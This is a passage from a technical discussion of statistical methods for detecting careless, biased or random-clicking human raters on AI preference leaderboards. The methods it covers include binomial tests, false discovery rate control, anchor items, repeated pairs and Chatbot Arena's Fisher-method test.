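Most of the flagged Mechanical Turk workers were also inaccurate, which suggests that the method detected carelessness among them. But nine of the thirteen flagged officers were at least as accurate as their group's average, and the officers check faces for a living and had volunteered without pay. A cut-off that allows 5% false flags would flag seven or eight honest people out of 152 for each pattern, so many of these flags may well be false. The buttons also meant "same" and "different" rather than left and right, so an officer who pressed "different" ten times in a row may have been strict rather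 than careless.

### Ties, "both bad" and repeated prompts

A rater can avoid choosing between the models by always pressing "tie" or "both bad". These votes favor neither side, so the side share misses them. Random placement doesn't imply any particular rate of such votes, so the site has to compare each rater's rate with the crowd's. In the first stage of RSI Arena, 12% of the votes that Huang and colleagues accepted were ties and 10% were "both bad". They counted each of these votes as half a win for each model, so a rater who presses nothing else pulls the models' scores closer together.

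Honest raters have different standards for calling a tie. One who presses "tie" 12% of the time has about a 0.04% chance of pressing it 10 or more times in 25 votes, but one who sees no real difference in a quarter of the pairs has a 7% chance. A rater who asks very hard questions may also press "both bad" most of the time and be right. A filter for these two buttons should therefore be more tolerant than a filter for raters who keep choosing the same side.

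Repeating a prompt is different from repeating a vote. Visitors to RSI Arena could write their own question or draw one from a shared bank, so two honest people could easily submit the same text. A site with such a bank should count repeats within one rater's record and ignore questions that came from the bank. Even then, some people put a favourite riddle to every new model, which is a sensible way to compare models. Arena's practice of thinning out frequent prompts suits these cases better than flagging the rater, because it limits how much one question can count without accusing anyone.

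### The binomial test

Buchholz and Latorre (2011), in *Crowdsourcing preference tests, and how to detect cheating*, ran 127 crowdsourced tests of computer-generated speech and found that at least one type of cheating became more common over time if left unchecked. A site therefore has to keep checking its raters, and it needs a clear limit on how one-sided a rater's choices may be.

The binomial test turns a one-sided record into a probability. If an honest rater chooses one given side with probability *p*, the chance of at least *k* votes for that side out of *n* is

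P(*X* ≥ *k*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* of the *n* votes go to that side. The test assumes that the rater's votes are independent and that *p* stays the same throughout.

Suppose a rater has chosen the second output in 23 of 25 votes. If honest raters choose each output equally often, *p* is 0.5 and every sequence of 25 votes is equally likely. There are 300 sequences with exactly 23 votes for the second output, 25 with 24, and one with 25, so the probability of at least 23 such votes is 326 out of 33,554,432, or about 0.00001. If honest raters choose the second output 60% of the time, the same formula gives about 0.0004.

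Small differences in the probability of a false flag matter on a large site. If 10,000 honest raters cast 25 votes each, a rule that flags anyone who chooses the second output 23 or more times would produce an average of 0.1 false flags when the raters choose evenly, and about 4 when they choose the second output 60% of the time. Honest raters also differ in how much they lean. One who chooses the second output 70% of the time has a 0.9% chance of being flagged, about twenty times the chance at 60%.

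A site can estimate the usual lean from raters it trusts and set a separate limit for each side. If those raters choose the second output 60% of the time, the probability of 19 or more votes for the first output out of 25 is about 0.0003, roughly as low as that of 23 or more for the second. With these limits, the site would flag raters who choose the second output at most 24% or at least 92% of the time, so the accepted range is not centred on 50%.

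A strict limit also misses many people with a strong position preference. Someone who presses the second button 80% of the time regardless of quality has only a 10% chance of reaching 23 out of 25. Relaxing the limit would catch more of them, but it would also wrongly flag more honest raters with a milder preference.

### Why a fixed percentage is unfair

If a site skips the calculation and flags everyone who chooses one side at least 90% of the time, it treats a rater with three votes the same as a rater with three hundred. A rater with three votes can reach 90% only by choosing the same side every time, and many honest raters will do that by chance.

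| Votes cast | Votes for one side needed for a flag | False flags if raters choose evenly | False flags with a 60% lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 25% | 28% |
| 5 | 5 | 6% | 9% |
| 10 | 9 | 2% | 5% |
| 25 | 23 | 0.002% | 0.04% |

A rule that flags raters whose votes are all the same would flag everyone who has cast only one vote. Chatbot Arena averaged fewer than three votes per user in the 2024 figures, so the rule would remove a large share of its honest raters.

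The binomial test avoids this by requiring a more one-sided record when a rater has cast few votes. If a site flags only records with a probability below 0.0001, and honest raters choose one side 60% of the time, a rater who always picks that side can't be flagged until they have cast 19 votes. The test therefore misses most casual visitors, including those who always press the same button. Each does little damage, but there may be many of them.

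### Controlling the share of false flags

The chance of flagging an honest rater is different from the chance that a flag is false. The 23-vote rule flags about 4 of the 10,000 honest raters with a 60% lean. About 4% of the flags are false if the site also has 100 raters who always press the second button, but half are false if it has only 4. The site doesn't know in advance how many of these second-button raters it has.

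The false discovery rate is the expected share of flags that are false. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, designed a method that aims to keep this rate at a chosen level, such as 10%, without knowing the number of biased raters. They describe each vote as

*y* = θᵢ − θⱼ + γᵣ + random noise

Here *y* is positive if rater *r* prefers the left output *i* and negative otherwise, θᵢ and θⱼ are the quality scores of the two outputs, and γᵣ is the rater's position preference. For most raters γᵣ should be zero. A positive value means the rater chooses the left output more often than its quality explains.

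A program estimates the scores and each rater's position preference, γᵣ, together. At first, a penalty holds every γᵣ at zero. As the program relaxes the penalty, the γᵣ values become non-zero one after another, starting with the raters for whom the evidence is strongest. If the penalty becomes too weak, honest raters also get non-zero values, so the program needs a stopping rule.

To find that point, Xu and colleagues give each rater an artificial term, called a knockoff, that statistically resembles the real position term but has no effect on the votes. The two terms are equally likely to appear first for an honest rater, but the real term usually appears first for a biased one. The number of knockoffs that appear before their real terms is therefore an estimate of the number of false flags. If the real term came first for 40 raters and the knockoff for 4, roughly 4 of the 40 flags are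 false, or 10%. The program flags as many raters as it can while keeping this estimate within the limit.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 150 simulated raters, 50 of whom had a position preference. Each rater compared all 120 possible pairs of 16 items. When the target share of false flags was 10%, the actual share was between about 10% and 13%, and the method found at least 48 of the 50 biased raters on average. It did so even when honest raters made mistakes on 40% of pairs. Most arena visitors cast far fewer than 120 votes, so the method probably won't work as well there.

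One of Xu and colleagues' real datasets contained 52,043 comparisons of image quality from 342 observers, covering 15 original images with 15 distorted versions each. For the first image, the method flagged 20 raters. Thirteen had clicked left every time, one of them 96 times, and the other seven had clicked left more often than right. The researchers checked the voting site and found that the left button was the default choice, so lazy raters could submit a vote without choosing anything. Removing the default would have prevented this, though raters could still have clicked a button without comparing the images.

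The method also considers how often a rater's choices match the overall ranking. In a dataset on how difficult texts were to read, two raters had each clicked left all six times, but the method flagged only one of them. That rater's choices matched the ranking in three of six cases, compared with five of six for the other rater. The distinction makes sense because, for the other rater, the better text may have been on the left almost every time. But six votes are weak evidence, because a rater who normally agrees with the ranking 80% of the time has about a 10% chance of matching it in three cases or fewer.

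Some of the other flags look even weaker. In a dataset on the attractiveness of universities, the method flagged 36 of 340 raters, including one who had cast a single vote. A limit on the false discovery rate applies to the whole list and doesn't guarantee that any one person on it was flagged correctly. A site that wants to ban people, and not just clean its data, should also require a minimum number of votes.

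As an alternative to deleting flagged raters, Xu and colleagues fit the scores again with a position term for each one, which corrects for the rater's lean but keeps the votes. This is useful for a rater who reads the easy pairs and clicks left when unsure, but less useful for one who always clicks left. After the correction, that rater's votes still count as evidence that the items in every pair are roughly equal, so they pull the scores together.

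### Careless raters with balanced records

None of these measures detects random clickers. On a site that places outputs at random, attentive raters and random clickers both produce sequences of lefts and rights that look like coin tosses, so collecting more votes doesn't help tell them apart. An honest rater with a slight lean toward one side will often look more suspicious than someone who clicks at random.

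Ba and colleagues tried to detect random clickers by the sequence of their answers, in a task where honest answers were also close to evenly split. With around 80 answers per rater, the method missed 82% of the random clickers. Even with 2,000 answers, a number few raters will ever reach, it missed 44%.

Random clicking may also be more common than repetition. Vuurens and colleagues manually examined 850 relevance judgements from 33 Mechanical Turk workers. They classed 9% of the workers as spammers who mostly repeated the same labels, and 30% as spammers who answered all or most questions at random. These percentages are rough because the sample is small and the researchers inferred the types partly from the answers.

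Partisans also look balanced, because they vote for their favourite model whichever side it appears on, and random placement splits those votes evenly between left and right. Raters who misread the instructions and always choose the worse output, another type that Ak and colleagues simulated, look balanced for the same reason. Their votes are wrong far more often than a random clicker's, but their side shares, runs and switches are all normal.

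## Anchor items with known answers

Checks for repetition miss random clickers, but anchor items can expose them. A rater who reads both outputs should get almost all anchors right, while someone who clicks randomly or always presses the same button gets about half right. Someone who has misread the instructions and picks the worse output gets nearly all wrong.

### Building an anchor

In tests of synthetic speech, an organiser can pair a recording of a person with a synthetic version of the same sentence. The choice is clear if the synthetic voice sounds robotic, but the pair is a poor anchor if that voice is nearly as good as a person's.

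An organiser can control the difference in quality between two outputs by damaging a good one. They can shuffle the sentences of an answer or add noise to a recording, then show the result next to the original. In the human tests for *QAScore* (2022), a method of scoring computer-written questions, 9 of the 20 questions in each batch were damaged or repeated as controls.

Arenas need anchors that work with whatever a visitor asks. In RSI Arena, Huang and colleagues mixed in comparisons where one of the two answers was off-topic. A site can make such an anchor for any question by showing an answer to a different question, though the visitor then gets only one useful answer.

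Building anchors from the answers of a very strong model and a very weak one avoids fake outputs, and the votes can still count towards the ranking. But the weaker model sometimes gives the better answer. On the arena scale, a model needs a lead of about 676 points to win 98 votes out of 100, and few pairs of models are that far apart. Even the experts in the 2024 Chatbot Arena check did not always prefer GPT-4-Turbo to much weaker models, so someone has to read each pair of answers before it can serve as an anchor.

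The organiser can also add a factual question to an ordinary pair. *LLMAdBench* (2026) studied advertising in chatbot answers. Its 12 annotators had to say which of two answers placed the advertisement earlier and then submit the advertisement's text. The organisers discarded records that failed either check and collected replacements in a second round. This method tests every vote without setting aside pairs as tests, although a rater can find an advertisement without judging the rest of the answer.

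### Testing the anchors first

A bad anchor makes honest raters look careless. Suppose honest raters miss a good anchor 2% of the time, and a site requires them to answer all five anchors correctly. About 90% of honest raters pass. If one of the five anchors is ambiguous and honest raters miss it 30% of the time, only about 65% pass.

*SemStyle* (2018), a study of computer-written image captions, started with a small set of clear examples labelled by its own team. It revised or removed the few that workers consistently got wrong, then added questions on which all three annotators had agreed. However, agreement among three people is weak evidence that a question has a clear answer. If honest raters split 60 to 40 on a pair, three raters will all choose the same output 28% of the time, compared with 0.6% for ten raters.

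A trial with trusted raters gives a better estimate of how often honest people miss anchor items. If they make 150 judgements on the anchors without a miss, the organiser can be about 95% confident that the average miss rate is below 2%. The average can still hide one bad anchor among many good ones, so the organiser should look at misses for each anchor separately.

A reward model, which is an AI model trained to predict which answer people prefer, can help find candidate anchor items. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses one to estimate the probability *p* that people prefer the first answer in each pair. It then selects the pairs with the most certain predictions, where *p* is furthest from 50%.

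They tried this on six preference datasets, including votes from Chatbot Arena. For the most certain tenth of pairs, the model's choice matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time in most datasets. That rate is high enough for a first selection but too low for a strict test, since a rater who matches each anchor 90% of the time would match all five anchors in a set of five only 59% of the time. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest having human experts filter the model's shortlist.

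### How many misses to allow

Suppose a rater misses each anchor with probability *s*, independently of the others. If the rule allows up to *m* misses in *n* anchors, the binomial formula gives the rater's chance of passing as

P(pass) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *s*ʲ (1 − *s*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = 0 to *m*

If no misses are allowed, a rater who misses each anchor with probability *s* passes all *n* anchors with probability (1 − *s*)ⁿ. A guesser choosing between two outputs has *s* = 0.5. The table assumes that an honest rater misses 2% of anchors. It also includes a half-reader, who judges half the pairs correctly, guesses on the rest, and so misses 25%.

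| Rule | Guessers who pass | Honest raters who pass | Half-readers who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 out of 3 | 12.5% | 94% | 42% |
| 5 out of 5 | 3% | 90% | 24% |
| 10 out of 10 | 0.1% | 82% | 6% |
| At least 9 out of 10 | 1% | 98% | 24% |
| At least 18 out of 20 | 0.02% | 99% | 9% |

Requiring raters to answer all ten anchors correctly excludes 18% of honest raters. Allowing one miss reduces that loss to 2% and still excludes about 99% of guessers. The nine-out-of-ten rule excludes fewer honest raters and more guessers than a five-out-of-five rule, but it requires five more anchors. It is no better at excluding half-readers, who are much harder to distinguish from honest raters in a short test.

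A strict rule can exclude many people when the anchors are easy to get wrong. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues gave participants five anchors in each of two word tasks and excluded anyone who missed even one from that task. Of 101 participants, 83 remained in the task of picking the most positive word, but only 63 in the task of putting the words in order. Two of the five anchors paired two negative words, such as "bad" and "horrible", which a careful person could easily put the wrong way round. If careful people missed each ordering anchor 9% of the time, the five-out-of-five rule alone would leave 63 of the 101. Other quality filters may have removed some people, but the same group took both tasks, so the large difference suggests that the ordering anchors were harder.

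A percentage threshold can be stricter than it looks when there are only a few checks. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, required annotators to pass at least 80% of its attention checks. With three checks, that meant passing all of them, so one annotator who passed two was excluded. An honest rater who slips on 2% of checks would have about a 6% chance of being excluded under the same rule.

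A fixed allowance for failed checks becomes stricter as the job gets longer. In *ConVAWG* (2026), a project on synthetic dialogues about violence against women and girls, annotators risked exclusion if they failed more than two checks. An honest rater who slips on 2% of checks has a 0.7% chance of failing more than two out of 20, but a 32% chance of failing more than two out of 100. The allowance should therefore grow with the number of checks a rater has seen.

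Sites that offer "tie" and "both bad" buttons also need a rule for scoring those votes on anchors. If only a vote for the better output counts as correct, someone who presses the four buttons at random passes each anchor 25% of the time. But an honest rater may reasonably press "both bad" if the supposedly good output is also poor, so each anchor needs one good output as well as one bad one.

### How many anchors to use, and where

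Every anchor takes time that a rater could have spent on an ordinary pair. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, calculated the best balance for people who estimate numbers, such as prices. In their simplest model, each worker has a personal bias, such as always guessing too high, and the organiser uses anchors to measure and subtract it. If each worker answers ℓ questions, of which *k* are anchors, the average squared error of the final estimates is proportional to

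(1 + 1/*k*) / (ℓ − *k*)

Adding anchors reduces error by improving the estimate of bias, but it leaves fewer ordinary answers, which increases error. The best number of anchors is roughly the square root of the number of questions, or more exactly 9 for 100 questions and 19 for 400. With 100 questions, the error is about two thirds larger with 1 anchor or 50 than with 9.

The best number of anchor items depends on the assumptions. For 100 questions, it rises to about 15 if workers differ in how erratic they are as well as in their bias. The organiser can also use the ordinary answers to measure bias, by comparing workers who answered the same questions. The best number then falls to about 5 in an example with 400 workers and 400 ordinary questions. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler found that the theory closely matched simulations and two real sets of estimates, of household prices and American football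 scores.

The square-root rule is only a rough guide for preference votes. It is meant for correcting workers' numerical estimates while keeping every worker. With preference votes, the organiser wants to exclude guessers, and an anchor usually gives only a pass or a fail. The number of anchors needed to catch a guesser doesn't depend on how many ordinary pairs that person has judged. For 25 questions the formula gives 4 anchors, and a guesser passes all 4 about 6% of the time. A visitor who votes twice answers too few questions for a meaningful test.

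Organisers often use more anchors early on. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* had about 10 checks per 100 items in its qualifying test, 5 in its pilot and 3 in the main round, with at least two per person in each phase. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected preferences between chatbot answers, 9.4% of training tasks were attention tests, and the organisers removed anyone who failed two. Each person did ten training tasks and so got about one test on average, which meant the rule could only remove people who happened to get more. During the main collection, the organisers instead asked for a written reason for 28% of judgements. Reading these reasons takes work, but they can show whether a person understood the answers, which a correct click can't.

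Anchors at the start don't catch people who give up later. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues placed theirs at questions 1, 2, 11, 12 and 21 of 25 to cover the beginning, middle and end. Someone who stopped reading after question 12 would face only one more anchor and, with two possible answers, would have a 50% chance of guessing it correctly. Spacing anchors evenly, with some randomness in their exact positions, shortens the stretches between checks.

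The correct answer should also appear equally often on each side. If four anchors have two correct answers on the left and two on the right, a rater who only presses left always misses two. With random placement, that rater has a 6% chance of passing all four.

### Anchors in a speech test and an arena

Buchholz and Latorre gave 103 anchors to 20 workers in their 2011 study of crowdsourced speech tests. Twelve workers got every anchor right and two missed one. Four scored close to chance, and the remaining two scored 92% and 78%.

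The best 14 workers missed only 2 of 1,442 answers (0.14%), so a 2% allowance for honest slips looks generous if the anchors are good. Almost any sensible rule would stop the four workers near chance. The two in between are harder to catch. If they judged some pairs correctly and guessed on the rest, the first guessed on about 16% of pairs and the second on about 44%. They would pass the nine-out-of-ten rule 81% and 32% of the time.

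A sample of 20 workers, four of them bad, is too small to estimate how common bad workers are. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. Few organisers could routinely use 103 anchors per person, but a trial of this size is a good way to find out how honest people perform before choosing a shorter test.

In RSI Arena, voters passed 100 of 102 off-topic checks in the first stage and 161 of 167 in the second. That is roughly one check for every 17 ordinary votes in the first stage and one for every 9 in the second, so a visitor who voted only a few times may never have seen one. The checks are therefore more useful for estimating how many votes in the whole crowd are guesses than for judging individuals. If ε is the share of votes that are guesses, *s* is the honest miss rate and *f* is the overall miss rate, then

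*f* = ε/2 + (1 − ε)*s*

and therefore

ε = (*f* − *s*) / (½ − *s*)

If honest raters never miss an off-topic answer, an estimated 4% of votes were guesses in the first stage and about 7% in the second. If honest raters miss 2% of off-topic answers, the estimates fall to zero and about 3%. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few misses. Even if honest raters never miss one, the share of guesses could have been as high as about 15% in either stage.

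Huang and colleagues do not specify whether these figures cover all voters or only those whose votes they accepted. If the figures cover only accepted voters, the high pass rates show that few random clickers got through the filters, but we can't infer from them how attentive the average visitor was or whether the rejected votes deserved rejection.

If the checks covered everyone, they also test the filters. The study rejected 23% of ordinary votes in the first stage. If these had all been coin tosses, and the same share of check votes had come from such raters, about 12 of the 102 checks should have failed. Only two did, so most of the rejected votes would have come from people who at least glanced at the answers. In the second stage, with 9% rejected, the same calculation predicts 7 failures, close to the actual 6. The first-stage rejections may still have been justified, because a rater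 can spot an off-topic answer at a glance without properly comparing the two answers.

### When the checks themselves make mistakes

The calculations so far assume a known slip rate for honest raters. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) shows how to do without one. It starts from a 2014 survey experiment with four checks. One, for example, told people to tick both red and green when asked for their favourite colour. Between 69% and 81% of people passed each check. The correlations between checks were only 0.41 to 0.47. They would have been 1 if all four checks had measured attention perfectly, because the same people would have passed every one.

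Nakamura and Imai prove that three checks are enough to estimate the share of attentive people, even though each check misclassifies some people. The intuition is that three checks provide as many numbers as there are unknowns. They sort people into eight groups, from those who passed all three to those who failed all three. Since the groups add up to 100%, their sizes provide seven separate numbers. The seven unknowns are the share of attentive people and each check's pass rates among attentive and inattentive people.

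The method requires a rater's results on the checks to be independent once we know whether the rater is attentive. Audio anchors would break this condition if a rater's headphones were faulty, because even an attentive rater would then fail all of them. Each rater also has to take at least three checks, which rules out most arena visitors but few paid workers.

In a second experiment, people read tips on spotting false news and then answered three comprehension questions. About 82% got each question right, but only 66% got all three. Nakamura and Imai estimate that more than 66% had taken in the tips. As in the pass-rule table, requiring a perfect score excludes people who were paying attention.

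### Paying raters who pass

A paid rater who knows about the anchors can adjust to them. Liu, Cai and colleagues analyse this with a principal-agent model, a standard economic model in which an employer (the principal) pays a worker (the agent) but can't see how hard the worker tries. The employer sets a base wage, a bonus and a test of *n* anchors, called "golden questions" in the paper. The worker then chooses how hard to try, weighing the bonus against the trouble of reading carefully. In one version of the model, effort is the share of pairs that the worker really judges, and the worker decides the rest by coin toss. The employer estimates this share from the golden questions and pays the bonus if the estimate is high enough.

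A longer test measures effort more precisely, so workers who choose their effort can cut back to just above the pass mark and still expect the bonus. If their effort were instead fixed and safely above the mark, the chance of failing by bad luck would fall exponentially as the test got longer, from 1% with 25 questions to roughly one in 100 million with 100.

In the model, the best margin above the pass mark shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log *n* / *n*). The random error in the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, almost as fast. The margin is therefore only about √(log *n*) times the typical error, and this grows very slowly. As a result, even under the best possible contract, the variance of the pass-or-fail result falls only at the rate

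1 / √(*n* log *n*)

For a worker who works as hard as the employer wants, this variance is close to the chance of unfairly losing the bonus. Increasing the number of questions from 25 to 100 cuts it by a factor of only about 2.4. The employer can raise the pass mark to keep effort at the desired level, but then good workers score close to it and some fail by chance. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using a few tens to about a hundred golden questions, partly because a small set is easier to cheat on.

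This applies to paid workers who understand the rule and respond to the bonus. Unpaid visitors have no bonus to lose, so the simpler calculation, which assumes fixed effort, probably describes them better.

The model also leads to two criteria for choosing anchors. Their answers should be highly certain, because an unusual answer on a controversial pair may reflect a different opinion rather than low effort. Anchors should also have the same format as ordinary pairs. If workers can tell them apart, they can read only the anchors and click through the rest, so the test would measure nothing about the ordinary votes.

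Liu, Cai and colleagues tested the second criterion on 90 Prolific workers, who each judged which response was safer in nine pairs. Two of the nine were golden questions, and getting both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 workers, the golden questions looked like ordinary pairs but had very clear answers. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added line telling them which response to select. These instructed checks are common in surveys, but they are easy to recognise, and workers can pass them without comparing the responses.

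| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, both golden questions right | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated better workers from worse ones by 11 points, compared with 7 for the instructed ones. The direction of this four-point difference fits the theory, but the difference could easily be chance, because the experiment had only 45 people in each group and seven other pairs per person.

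The right-hand column shows that workers who failed a golden question still got more than 80% of the other pairs right, whereas guessers would have got about 50%. So most of the workers who failed were reading at least some of the time. Removing all their votes would discard many good ones, and two anchors are too few to justify that.

### Showing the same pair twice

Repeated pairs test raters without requiring a known answer. The site shows a pair again later, with the sides swapped, and checks whether the rater prefers the same output. A rater who clicks randomly repeats their choice about half the time. Someone who always presses left contradicts themselves every time, but would look perfectly consistent if the sides stayed the same.

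Honest raters contradict themselves too, especially on close pairs. If a rater would choose output A with probability *p* each time, and the two choices are independent, the chance of making the same choice twice is

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

The chance that a rater gives the same answer twice is 82% for a 90-to-10 preference and 68% for an 80-to-20 preference. For the 59-to-41 pairs typical of a leaderboard, it is 52%, close to the 50% expected from someone answering at random. The test therefore works only on pairs where the rater has a fairly strong preference.

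In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions, where only one answer drew on personal information about them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged some pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much" better and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly" better, though the second figure is hard to distinguish from a coin toss because it comes from only 29 comparisons. Participants had good reason to care about answers to their own questions, so the low figures probably reflect weak preferences more than carelessness. Also, a repeat judgment of "about the same" didn't count as agreement.

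Experts comparing paintings were more consistent. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) gave each of its 15 expert annotators 30 repeated pairs, with at least ten other pairs in between. They agreed with their earlier choices between 78.3% and 93.3% of the time, and the organisers excluded nobody. Someone guessing every time would match at least 23 of 30 earlier choices only 0.3% of the time, so 30 repeats are enough to rule out constant guessing. But the experts may have been consistent partly because they recognised paintings and remembered their earlier choices. Waiting three days before repeating a pair reduces that problem but gives people time to change their minds.

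A site should therefore compare a rater's consistency with that of trusted raters on the same pairs, rather than with a fixed standard such as 80%. Even then, a rater who always backs the same model will look perfectly consistent.

### Easy anchors and familiar ones

Passing an anchor test shows that a rater can tell a very good output from a very bad one and was paying attention when the anchors appeared. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, one annotator passed the attention checks but was excluded for agreeing too little with the others on whether comments were negative. Checks that ask people to select a particular answer can't detect a misunderstanding of the task. Raters who favour a particular model can also pass, because they have no reason to vote dishonestly on an off-topic answer unless it carries that model's name or style.

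Harder anchors give more information about how raters judge close pairs, but the organiser needs more of them. Suppose honest raters get a harder anchor right 90% of the time, and skimmers, who read only the first few lines, get it right 60% of the time. If the organiser uses 20 of these anchors and allows up to four misses, 96% of honest raters and 5% of skimmers pass. With five easy anchors, the skimmers might all pass, since the first line is enough to spot an off-topic answer.

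Anchors also leave fewer votes for the ranking, which widens its confidence intervals. If one vote in ten goes to an artificial anchor, the intervals become about 5% wider. If controls take up 9 of 20 items, as in *QAScore*, the intervals would be about 35% wider.

Raters can learn to recognise anchors, particularly repeated ones. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that workers notice and flag repeated questions when the pool is small. If a site draws 5 anchors at random from a pool of 50 for each batch of work, a rater has a 42% chance of seeing at least one familiar anchor in the second batch. The *SemStyle* organisers never showed a worker the same anchor twice, which limited how much each person could do. They enlarged the pool partly to let workers complete more tasks.

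Selecting anchors from ordinary pairs, as Liu, Cai and colleagues do, makes it easier to keep adding new ones and harder for raters to recognise them by their format. It doesn't stop raters from sharing answers, so a site should also retire anchors after a while. A sudden rise in the pass rate on old anchors, with no similar rise on new ones, is a good sign that raters have learned the old answers.

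## Comparing a rater's votes with everyone else's

A rater who waits a while and then clicks at random passes the filters for time and repetition, and the site can catch them with anchor items only if it has prepared some. Comparing raters with each other requires only the votes the site already has. If a rater keeps choosing the model that most people like less, they may not be reading the responses. A single vote against the majority means little, so a useful test has to combine many votes.

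### Chatbot Arena's 2024 test

Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS described such a test in their 2024 paper on Chatbot Arena. The test treats each IP address as a rater and compares every new vote with past votes on the same two models. The order of the models in each pair is fixed, regardless of which side of the screen they appear on. A vote is 0 if the first model wins and 1 if the second wins.

The test gives each vote a p-value, which measures how unusual the vote is among past votes on that pair:

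p = (1 + past votes with at least this value) / (1 + all past votes on the pair)

If the rater chooses the second model, p is roughly the share of past votes that model won, so a vote for a model that rarely wins has a small p. If the rater chooses the first model, the value is 0, and p is always 1 because every past vote is at least 0.

Fisher's method, a standard technique from the 1920s, combines the p-values of a rater's first *j* votes into one sum:

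*M* = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pⱼ)

A p of 1 adds nothing to the sum, a p of 0.5 adds 1.4, and a p of 0.05 adds 6.0. If an honest rater's p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, *M* would follow a chi-square distribution with 2*j* degrees of freedom, which has an average of 2*j*. The test flags the rater if *M* falls far into the upper tail of that distribution.

The test checks *M* at only five moments, chosen at random from the rater's first 100 votes so that a cheat can't prepare for them. An honest rater could be flagged by chance at any of the five checks, so the test divides α, the accepted risk of a false flag, by five. With α = 0.1, each check flags only sums in the top 2% of the curve, which keeps the total risk at 10% or less.

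Here is the calculation for a rater's first five votes, if every pair has 99 past votes and none of them are ties:

| Vote | Past votes for the second model | Rater's choice | p | Added to *M* | *M* so far | Threshold (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 99 | Second | 0.10 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 59 of 99 | Second | 0.60 | 1.0 | 5.6 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 79 of 99 | First | 1.00 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 15.0 |
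| 4 | 4 of 99 | Second | 0.05 | 6.0 | 11.6 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 19 of 99 | Second | 0.20 | 3.2 | 14.8 | 21.2 |

This rater went against the majority in four of the five votes. An honest rater would go against it on those four pairs only about once in 7,000 times, but *M* never comes close to the threshold. LMSYS also tried a looser setting, α = 0.3, which lowers the threshold after five votes to 17.7, still too high to flag this rater.

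Part of the reason is the third vote, in which the rater chose a model that had won only 20 of 99 past votes. The vote added nothing to the sum because that model was first in the pair. If the two models had been in the opposite order, p would have been 0.21 and the sum would have reached 18.0, enough to flag the rater at the looser setting. The result can therefore depend on the arbitrary order of the models.

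The other reason is that the threshold rises by about 2 per vote, while votes with only two possible values produce much smaller sums. On an evenly matched pair, honest raters and random clickers both add about 0.7 per vote on average. On pairs that honest raters split 90 to 10, with the stronger model shown second half the time, a random clicker adds 1.2 per vote, so their sum falls further behind the threshold with every vote. Even a rater who always picks the weaker model on such pairs adds only 2.3 per vote. After 100 votes their sum would average about 230, still below the threshold of 243.

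The test also skips most casual visitors. Someone who votes three times has only about a 14% chance of reaching any of the five checks, and the average visitor in the 2024 figures voted fewer than three times.

LMSYS described its use of the procedure as heuristic. It suggested e-values, a newer measure of statistical evidence, as a more rigorous replacement that could handle the dependence between a rater's p-values. However, the e-value variants it tried had too little statistical power to detect anomalous users.

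Arena's changelog lists a filter from September 2025 that removes raters with statistically anomalous voting patterns. That description fits the 2024 test but also many others, so the weaknesses of the 2024 formula may not apply to Arena in 2026.

### What the test caught

LMSYS tried the test on 50 users. Half were the 25 anomalous users it had picked out by hand because their prompts were repetitive or meaningless. The other half were a random sample of users with at least 50 votes, whose prompts LMSYS had inspected and found normal. The LMSYS paper gives these results:

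| Setting | Anomalous users flagged | Normal users flagged | Share of anomalous users caught | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (α = 0.1) | 13 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 52% | 93% |
| Loose (α = 0.3) | 21 of 25 | 8 of 25 | 84% | 72% |

LMSYS summed this up as a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 60 to 70%. A true positive rate normally means the share of bad users that a test catches, which was 52% at the strict setting and 84% at the loose one. The 90% figure instead matches the share of strict flags that were correct, 13 of 14. Similarly, the true negative figure matches the share of unflagged users who were normal, which was 24 of 36 (67%) at the strict setting. A true negative rate normally means the share of normal users who were not flagged, which was 24 of 25 (96%) at that setting.

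The strict test missed almost half of the anomalous users, although the 90% figure could be read to mean that it missed only one in ten. On a real site, a smaller share of its flags would be correct, because anomalous users are rarer there than in this trial, where they made up half of the users.

With only 25 users in each group, these rates are rough. The true share of anomalous users that the strict setting catches could be from about 31% to 72%, and with one false flag among 25 normal users, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 20%. LMSYS looked at the anomalous users it had missed and found users who behaved normally some of the time.

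The eight false flags at the loose setting are hard to explain, because under the printed formula a rater who votes like the crowd should almost never reach even the loose threshold. These eight people may have had very unusual preferences, but even someone who always votes for the weaker model would barely reach it. More likely, the version LMSYS ran differed from the printed formula, for instance in how it turned votes into numbers. In that case, we can learn little from the trial about how well the printed formula would work on another site.

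### Checks at SciArena and 3D Arena

At least one other site has adopted the formula. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an arena where researchers compare AI answers to questions about scientific literature. Its leaderboard counts votes from the public only if the voter passes Chatbot Arena's test and agrees to the terms of use.

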